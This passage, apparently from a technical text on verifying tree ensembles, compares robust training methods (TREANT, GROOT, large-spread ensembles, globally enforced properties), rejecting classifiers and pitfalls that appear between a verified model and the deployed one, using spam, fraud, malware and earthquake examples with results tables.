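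The attacker can distribute the movable points between the two sides in exponentially many ways, but TREANT doesn't need to list them. If $\ell$ is convex, the worst-case total is a convex function of the two predictions, so a standard numerical optimiser can find its minimum.

Later splits can undo this. In the example, splitting the right side again on a feature that the attacker can't change gives two leaves that predict 1 and 2. The third point would have an error of only 1 in the first of these leaves, so the attacker now leaves it on the left of the tree, where its error is 2.25. The worst-case total rises from 3.7 to 3.75. TREANT prevents such reversals by adding constraints that keep the attacker's earlier best move at least as good as any other. Here they raise the first leaf's prediction from 1 to 1.5, and the total falls to 3.

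Calzavara and colleagues compared forests of TREANT trees with adversarial boosting, Kantchelian and colleagues' method of adding altered examples to the training data. They measured AUC, the probability that a model scores a random positive input above a random negative one, while an exhaustive attack altered the test inputs. The two methods scored about the same at the smallest attack budgets. At the largest, TREANT scored 0.887 and adversarial boosting 0.793 on census data, 0.801 and 0.732 on wine quality, and 0.744 and 0.622 on credit-card defaults.

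Later evidence is less favourable. Gerlach and colleagues compared eight ways of training tree ensembles, tuned each for accuracy both with and without attacks, and measured robustness exactly against an $L_\infty$ attacker. The table gives the median accuracy under attack and, in brackets, the time to train the final model. GROOT, Vos and Verwer's method, evaluates each candidate split in constant time, whereas TREANT runs an optimiser.

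| Dataset | Standard forest | GROOT forest | TREANT forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 0.86 (0.08 s) | 0.86 (0.40 s) | 0.77 (539 s) |
| Ionosphere | 0.83 (0.15 s) | 0.92 (0.53 s) | 0.88 (2,905 s) |
| German credit | 0.70 (0.04 s) | 0.69 (0.57 s) | 0.66 (1,443 s) |
| Adult | 0.84 (0.27 s) | 0.84 (0.63 s) | Time limit |
| Microsoft malware | 0.41 (0.62 s) | 0.58 (3.2 s) | Time limit |
| IEEE fraud | 0.10 (0.32 s) | 0.76 (2.5 s) | Time limit |

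TREANT took more than 1,000 times as long as GROOT and was no more robust on any dataset. It did not finish on the three larger datasets within the 48-hour limit, which also covered tuning and verification. The standard forest matched GROOT on three of the six datasets, so tuning an ordinary model for robustness is a sensible first step.

The fraud result is odd because Gerlach and colleagues chose the attack size to fool a tuned random forest on about 10% of the inputs it classified correctly, but the standard forest in the table was fooled on 87% of its correctly classified inputs. The direction of the result is credible, since two other robust methods also scored above 0.7 on this dataset, but the size of the gap may not be typical.

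This comparison doesn't test TREANT's main strength, its ability to model attackers with budgets, one-way changes and different costs per feature. GROOT is the better choice against a plain $L_\infty$ attacker, but TREANT may be worth an hour of training when the attacker is described by rules and the dataset has a few thousand records.

No robust training method guarantees anything about new inputs, as TREANT's fragile Sensorless tree showed, so the new model needs its own proofs.

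### Keeping thresholds apart

Another approach is to train a model that is easy to verify. Ensembles are hard to verify because changing one feature can affect several trees at once. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (2023) avoids this with large-spread ensembles, in which any two thresholds on the same feature in different trees are more than $2k$ apart, where $k$ is the most an attacker can change a feature. The thresholds an attacker can reach by changing one feature of an input are at most $2k$ apart, so they all belong to the same tree. Attacks on different trees therefore change different features and can't interfere.

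The additive example with three trees is not large-spread because $T_1$ and $T_2$ both split $x_1$ at 5, which caused the quick test's false alarm at $(4.8, 3)$. If $T_2$ split $x_1$ at 7 instead, the two thresholds would be far enough apart for $k = 0.5$. The attacker could raise $x_1$ to 5.2, which would change the output of $T_1$ to $-2$ and leave that of $T_2$ at $-0.5$. The quick test would again give a minimum of $-2.5$, but the attacker could now achieve it.

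The 2023 method prunes ordinary voting forests until they meet the condition. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* extends the idea to additive ensembles, using a modified version of LightGBM that excludes any threshold too close to a threshold in an earlier tree. For an $L_\infty$ attacker, the quick test is exact on these models, so verifying an input takes time linear in the number of nodes.

The problem remains NP-hard for $L_0$, $L_1$, Euclidean and similar attackers, because the changes used to attack individual trees all count toward one shared limit. Suppose the leaves of the tree in the running example output 0.2, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.6, from left to right. At $(9.1, 0.1)$ the output is 0.2. Raising $x_1$ by just over 0.9 increases it to 0.3, while raising $x_2$ by just over 4.9 increases it to 0.8. Which change is better for the attacker depends on what the attacker could do to the other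 trees with the rest of the limit.

This is a version of the knapsack problem, which asks for the most valuable set of items under a weight limit. Dynamic programming solves it in time proportional to the number of trees, the leaves per tree and the size of the allowance in whole units. That is fast for an $L_0$ attacker, whose allowance is a few features. For distances, the verifier first has to convert fractions to whole numbers. Rounding each distance down and the allowance up keeps the result sound but may cause false alarms.

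The table compares large-spread models with ordinary LightGBM models. The accuracies are for the best model of each kind. The times are for 500 test inputs, on ordinary and large-spread models of the same size. Silva verified the ordinary models against $L_\infty$ attackers, and the mixed-integer program verified them against the other attackers.

| Dataset | Attacker | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, large-spread | Time, ordinary | Time, large-spread |
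|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | $L_\infty$, 0.015 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 3,448 s | 4 s |
| MNIST | $L_\infty$, 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1 s | 13 s |
| Webspam | $L_\infty$, 0.0008 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 2,142 s | 4 s |
| Webspam | $L_0$, 3 features | 0.99 | 0.96 | 902 s | 2 s |
| Webspam | $L_1$, 0.004 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 424 s | 5 s |

The large-spread models lost no accuracy in any of the nine $L_\infty$ settings and at most 0.03 in the others. Their robustness scores were also exact in cases where the ordinary models' scores could only be bounded. With ten seconds per input, Silva could only narrow the ordinary Webspam model's score to between 0.61 and 0.97, while the large-spread model's score was exactly 0.96. Silva's quick result on MNIST shows that the large-spread restriction isn't always necessary.

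All these $L_\infty$ attackers are weak, and the restriction becomes more severe as $k$ grows. For features scaled from 0 to 1, the attack size of 0.20 that the 2022 experiments used on Sensorless would require gaps of more than 0.4, so at most three trees could split on any one feature. For an $L_0$ attacker, who can set a feature to any value, no two trees can share a feature. The owner also has to choose $k$ before training. For example, checking resilience with attack size $d$ and neighbourhood size $e$ requires a model trained for $k = d + e$.

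### Enforcing properties at every input

Both approaches so far measure success on test inputs. In *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2021) train models to satisfy chosen properties at every possible input. Some of these properties concern low-cost features, which an attacker can set to any value with trivial effort. In the definitions below, a positive score means the model classifies the input as malicious.

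- **Monotonicity:** raising a given feature never lowers the score (or never raises it, for features that make an input less suspicious).
- **Score stability:** changing a single low-cost feature to any value moves the score by at most a constant $c$.
- **High confidence:** if the model gives an input at least a 98% probability of being malicious, changing low-cost features can't make it look benign.
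- **Redundancy:** to evade such a confident detection, the attacker must change at least one feature in each of several groups.
- **Small neighbourhood:** if no feature changes by more than $\varepsilon$ standard deviations, the score changes by at most $c\varepsilon$.

They call the second property "stability", but it limits changes in the score rather than in the prediction. A model can therefore satisfy it and still change its prediction, or violate it without ever changing its prediction.

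The team studied 6,125 advertisements for Twitter accounts on an underground forum to decide which features are cheap to change. Accounts with names of up to four characters cost $1,598 on average, while accounts with longer names cost $298. The threat model therefore lets spammers freely change a name's length only if it stays at five characters or more.

Ordinary XGBoost models failed score stability on all three datasets tested, which covered websites that secretly mine cryptocurrency, Twitter spam accounts and Twitter spam links. On the spam account dataset, they failed all five properties.

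The training method alternates between adding a tree to improve the model's accuracy and using an integer program to search for a pair of inputs that violates a property. Each pair it finds becomes a constraint on the model's outputs, and the method retrains the model under all the constraints found so far until no violation remains. For example, one early mining detector gave a website with three background processes a lower score than an otherwise identical site with one, so the new constraint required the first site's score to be at least as high as the second's. The method can fail to find a model, but any model it returns satisfies every property.

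The table gives the results for Twitter spam accounts. Each row is a model trained with the new method, except for the two XGBoost models.

| Model | Spam detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 87.0% | 2.3% |
| XGBoost with built-in monotonicity | 86.7% | 2.7% |
| Monotonicity | 83.2% | 3.2% |
| Score stability | 86.0% | 2.1% |
| High confidence | 86.1% | 2.6% |
| Redundancy | 85.5% | 3.2% |
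| Small neighbourhood | 83.9% | 2.5% |
| All five properties | 81.6% | 2.4% |

The model with all five properties has six trees instead of ten, which may explain some of its drop in performance. Enforcing score stability alone had little effect on performance here, but on spam links it lowered detection from 99.0% to 92.9% and raised false alarms from 1.5% to 3.3%. On mining websites, enforcing four properties together raised false alarms from 0.3% to 3.2%. A tenfold increase would be a serious problem for a tool that checks mostly harmless websites, although Chen and colleagues describe the overall impact as modest.

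Training was also slow, with a median time of 25 minutes for mining websites, 29 hours for spam accounts and three days for spam links, compared with one minute for XGBoost. If monotonicity is the only requirement, XGBoost's built-in option is faster and was more accurate on both Twitter datasets.

On spam links, the model trained for high confidence detected 97.6% of the spam, because it could still use the low-cost features in uncertain cases. Deleting these features would be simpler and would make the model insensitive to them, but a model without them detected only 79.9% of the spam.

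Large-spread models offer a weaker guarantee with much less computation. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* checks score stability, the small-neighbourhood property and a stricter form of high confidence around each test input of the two Twitter datasets. The models passed at every test input, each check took at most 12 seconds, and accuracy fell by at most 0.02. These checks don't cover accounts unlike those in the test set, which the whole-space properties are meant to cover.

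### Physical rules and capped scores

After retraining with monotonicity constraints, the earthquake model satisfied only the rule that stronger shaking must never lower the score. Kumar then switched to an explainable boosting machine, a simpler model that adds up one function for each feature and one for each of several pairs of features.

With constraints on all four features, this model satisfied three of the four rules. It still broke the rule against predicting spreading where groundwater is deeper than 5 m, giving a probability of 50.3% at 5.003 m. A monotonicity constraint can force the score to fall as depth increases, but it can't force the score below zero by any particular depth.

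The model's accuracy was 67.2%, compared with 80.1% for the same kind of model without constraints. Always predicting "no spreading" would be correct at about 58% of the sites, so the constraints removed more than half of the model's advantage over that baseline. Kumar trained 33 variants, and none was both fully compliant and more than 80% accurate.

A simpler repair, capping the model's score, may work better. Three of the rules have the form "under these conditions, never predict spreading", and a short piece of code can cap the score at zero wherever those conditions hold. Kumar mentions capping outputs as a possible extension but doesn't test it. Applied to the constrained XGBoost model, capping would guarantee that all four rules hold. The rule about shaking would still hold because capping only lowers scores, and a site can leave the capped region but never enter it as shaking grows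 stronger. Accuracy could change only at sites where the cap reverses a prediction.

Kumar found a much faster way to prove monotonicity. If no tree's output falls as shaking increases, the sum can't fall either, so checking the trees one by one is enough. This took 0.6 seconds for 100 trees, while comparing two copies of the whole model took 480 seconds. The shortcut can raise false alarms for a model trained without constraints, since a fall in one tree may be offset by rises in others.

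### Refusing to answer

An owner who can't retrain the model can make it answer only inside the proven stable region $S'$. The resulting rejecting classifier returns $g(x)$ if $x$ is in $S'$ and gives no answer otherwise. If it accepts two inputs $x$ and $y$, and the attacker can turn $x$ into $y$, both get the same label. This is because the model is stable at every $x$ in $S'$, so $g(z) = g(x)$ for every $z$ in $A(x)$, including $y$.

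In use, however, the classifier receives only the altered input $y$. If it would have rejected the original $x$, the proof doesn't apply. This doesn't matter if the attacker can undo every change, as when each feature can move equally far up and down. The attacker could then also turn $y$ into $x$. If the classifier accepts $y$, the model is stable there, so $g(x) = g(y)$ and the accepted label matches the model's prediction for the original.

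The guarantee can fail against a one-way attacker. With a budget of 3, the spam filter is unstable at the message with 3 links and 6 flagged words, so the rejecting classifier would not classify it. But the spammer can cut the message to 2 links and 4 flagged words. The filter is stable at this message because cutting links or words never turns an accepted message into spam, so the rejecting classifier accepts it as legitimate.

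The remedy is to compute the stable region for the reversed attacker, who can add up to 2 links and 4 flagged words. This covers the messages that an input could have come from, and the same analysis can compute it with the signs of the intervals flipped. The altered message is then unstable, because adding a link and two flagged words changes its classification back to spam.

This would restrict the filter severely in this example. Among messages from domains at most 365 days old, the filter could call a message legitimate only if it had no links and no flagged words. It could not accept a message with 2 links and 1 flagged word, for instance, because that message might be a disguised version of one with 5 flagged words.

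Leino and colleagues use the same idea for neural networks. They call a model globally robust if any two inputs within a distance $\varepsilon$ get the same label or the model rejects at least one of them. They ensure this by accepting an input only if its prediction is stable for changes of up to $\varepsilon/2$. Half the distance is enough because the midpoint between two accepted inputs at most $\varepsilon$ apart is within $\varepsilon/2$ of both, so both must have the midpoint's label.

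The argument carries over to trees if the attacker can move each feature equally far in both directions, and it reduces the number of rejections. Take the running tree, an attacker who can change one feature by at most 1, and inputs spread evenly over the square from 0 to 20. The full limit rejects the entire unstable region, which is 44 of the 400 units, or 11%. With a limit of 0.5, the region to reject has an area of

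$$9.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 3.5 + 0.5 \times 3.5 + 9.5 \times 1 = 22.5,$$

or 5.6% of the square. The four terms are the vertical strips with $x_1$ up to 9.5, from 9.5 to 10, from 10 to 10.5 and above 10.5.

The smaller region gives a weaker guarantee. Both versions reject the input $(5, 5.4)$, where the tree predicts $-1$, but an attacker can lower $x_2$ to 4.4, where the tree predicts $+1$. The full-limit version rejects the changed input, while the half-limit version accepts it because a change of 0.5 can't take it back across the threshold at 5. Under the half limit, an attacker can therefore benefit from changing an input that would have been rejected, so the full limit is safer in security applications.

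The rejection rate depends on where the inputs lie. If $x_2$ ranged only from 4 to 9, all 44 unstable units would remain in a space of 100, and the full limit would reject 44% of inputs. The rejection rate can be similar on real data. If the two Sensorless trees of depth 5 from the 2022 experiments answered only in their stable regions, the standard tree would reject about 7% of the test inputs and the TREANT tree about 50%.

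*An Analysis of Robustness of Non-Lipschitz Networks* (2020) reaches a similar conclusion for other classifiers. Letting them abstain can make them provably robust, but classifiers that abstain often will answer "don't know" even on natural inputs.

An attacker can also cause rejections deliberately. The running tree is stable at $(5, 6.5)$, but lowering $x_2$ to 5.5 moves the input into the unstable region. The defence therefore also depends on how the system handles rejected inputs. If a mail server delivers every message that the filter won't classify, a rejection helps the spammer as much as an evasion. Sending rejected messages to human reviewers is safer, but an attacker could cause more rejections than the reviewers can handle.

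Leino and colleagues can check each input with little computation because they bound how fast the network's output can change anywhere. A tree has no such bound, since its output jumps at thresholds, but the small-neighbourhood property can limit how far small input changes move the output. In the experiments on spam accounts, it guaranteed that changes of up to 0.1 standard deviations move the score by at most 5. Any prediction with a score above 5 or below $-5$ is therefore stable against these changes, and confirming this doesn't require computing a stable region or running a verifier.

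### Checks before deployment

A proof applies to the model the verifier analysed, but the deployed program may differ slightly from that model. The earthquake study documents two such differences in XGBoost, which stores the base score separately and uses 32-bit numbers.

Rounding can change which branch an input takes. Suppose a tree tests whether $x < 0.1$ and stores the threshold as the closest 32-bit number, about 0.1000000015. An input of 0.1 held in 64 bits is slightly below the stored threshold and goes left, but the same input rounded to 32 bits equals the threshold and goes right. The verifier must therefore round inputs exactly as the deployed program does. It must also use the same comparison, since some libraries test $x < v$ and others $x \le v$.

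Running each counterexample through the real model, as Kumar did, catches false alarms but not the more dangerous error, in which a faulty encoding hides a real counterexample. Comparing the outputs of the encoded and deployed models on many inputs can reveal such errors. Kumar did this on 20 test sites for the explainable boosting machine, and the outputs agreed to within $10^{-12}$. This check would reveal a missing constant but probably not a wrong branch at a threshold. A stronger test includes inputs exactly on each threshold and just to either side of it.

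Changing the preprocessing can also invalidate a proof, even if the trees stay the same. Suppose a model receives byte counts divided by the largest count in the training data, which is 100,000. A threshold of 0.3 then means 30,000 bytes. If someone recalculates the scaling on new data with a maximum of 200,000, the same threshold means 60,000 bytes, and every proof stated in bytes is void. Storing the scaling constants with the model prevents this. A proof that assumes complete records also doesn't cover an attacker who leaves a field blank, because XGBoost sends missing values down a default branch at each node.

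Proofs can also rely on assumptions about valid inputs. Chen and colleagues' verifier treats the tests $x < 0.2$ and $x < 0.3$ as identical for a feature that takes only whole numbers, and it assumes that counts are never negative. The deployed system has to enforce these limits, or an attacker could submit a value the proof excluded. Kumar's proofs cover fixed ranges for the four features, and two of the 7,291 sites in the study's dataset fall outside them. A deployed model should reject such inputs or flag them as unverified.

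Any change to the trees, the cut-off, the preprocessing or the software library calls for a new verification. Repeating the old tests is a poor substitute, because tests can miss violations that a solver finds. Kumar evaluated the original earthquake model on a regular grid of 1.6 billion points, which took about three minutes, and found no violation of the rule covering sites far from a free face under weak shaking. The solver found one in 0.19 seconds. The grid missed the violations because they lay between 2.500 and 2.505 km from the free face, a range narrower than one grid step.
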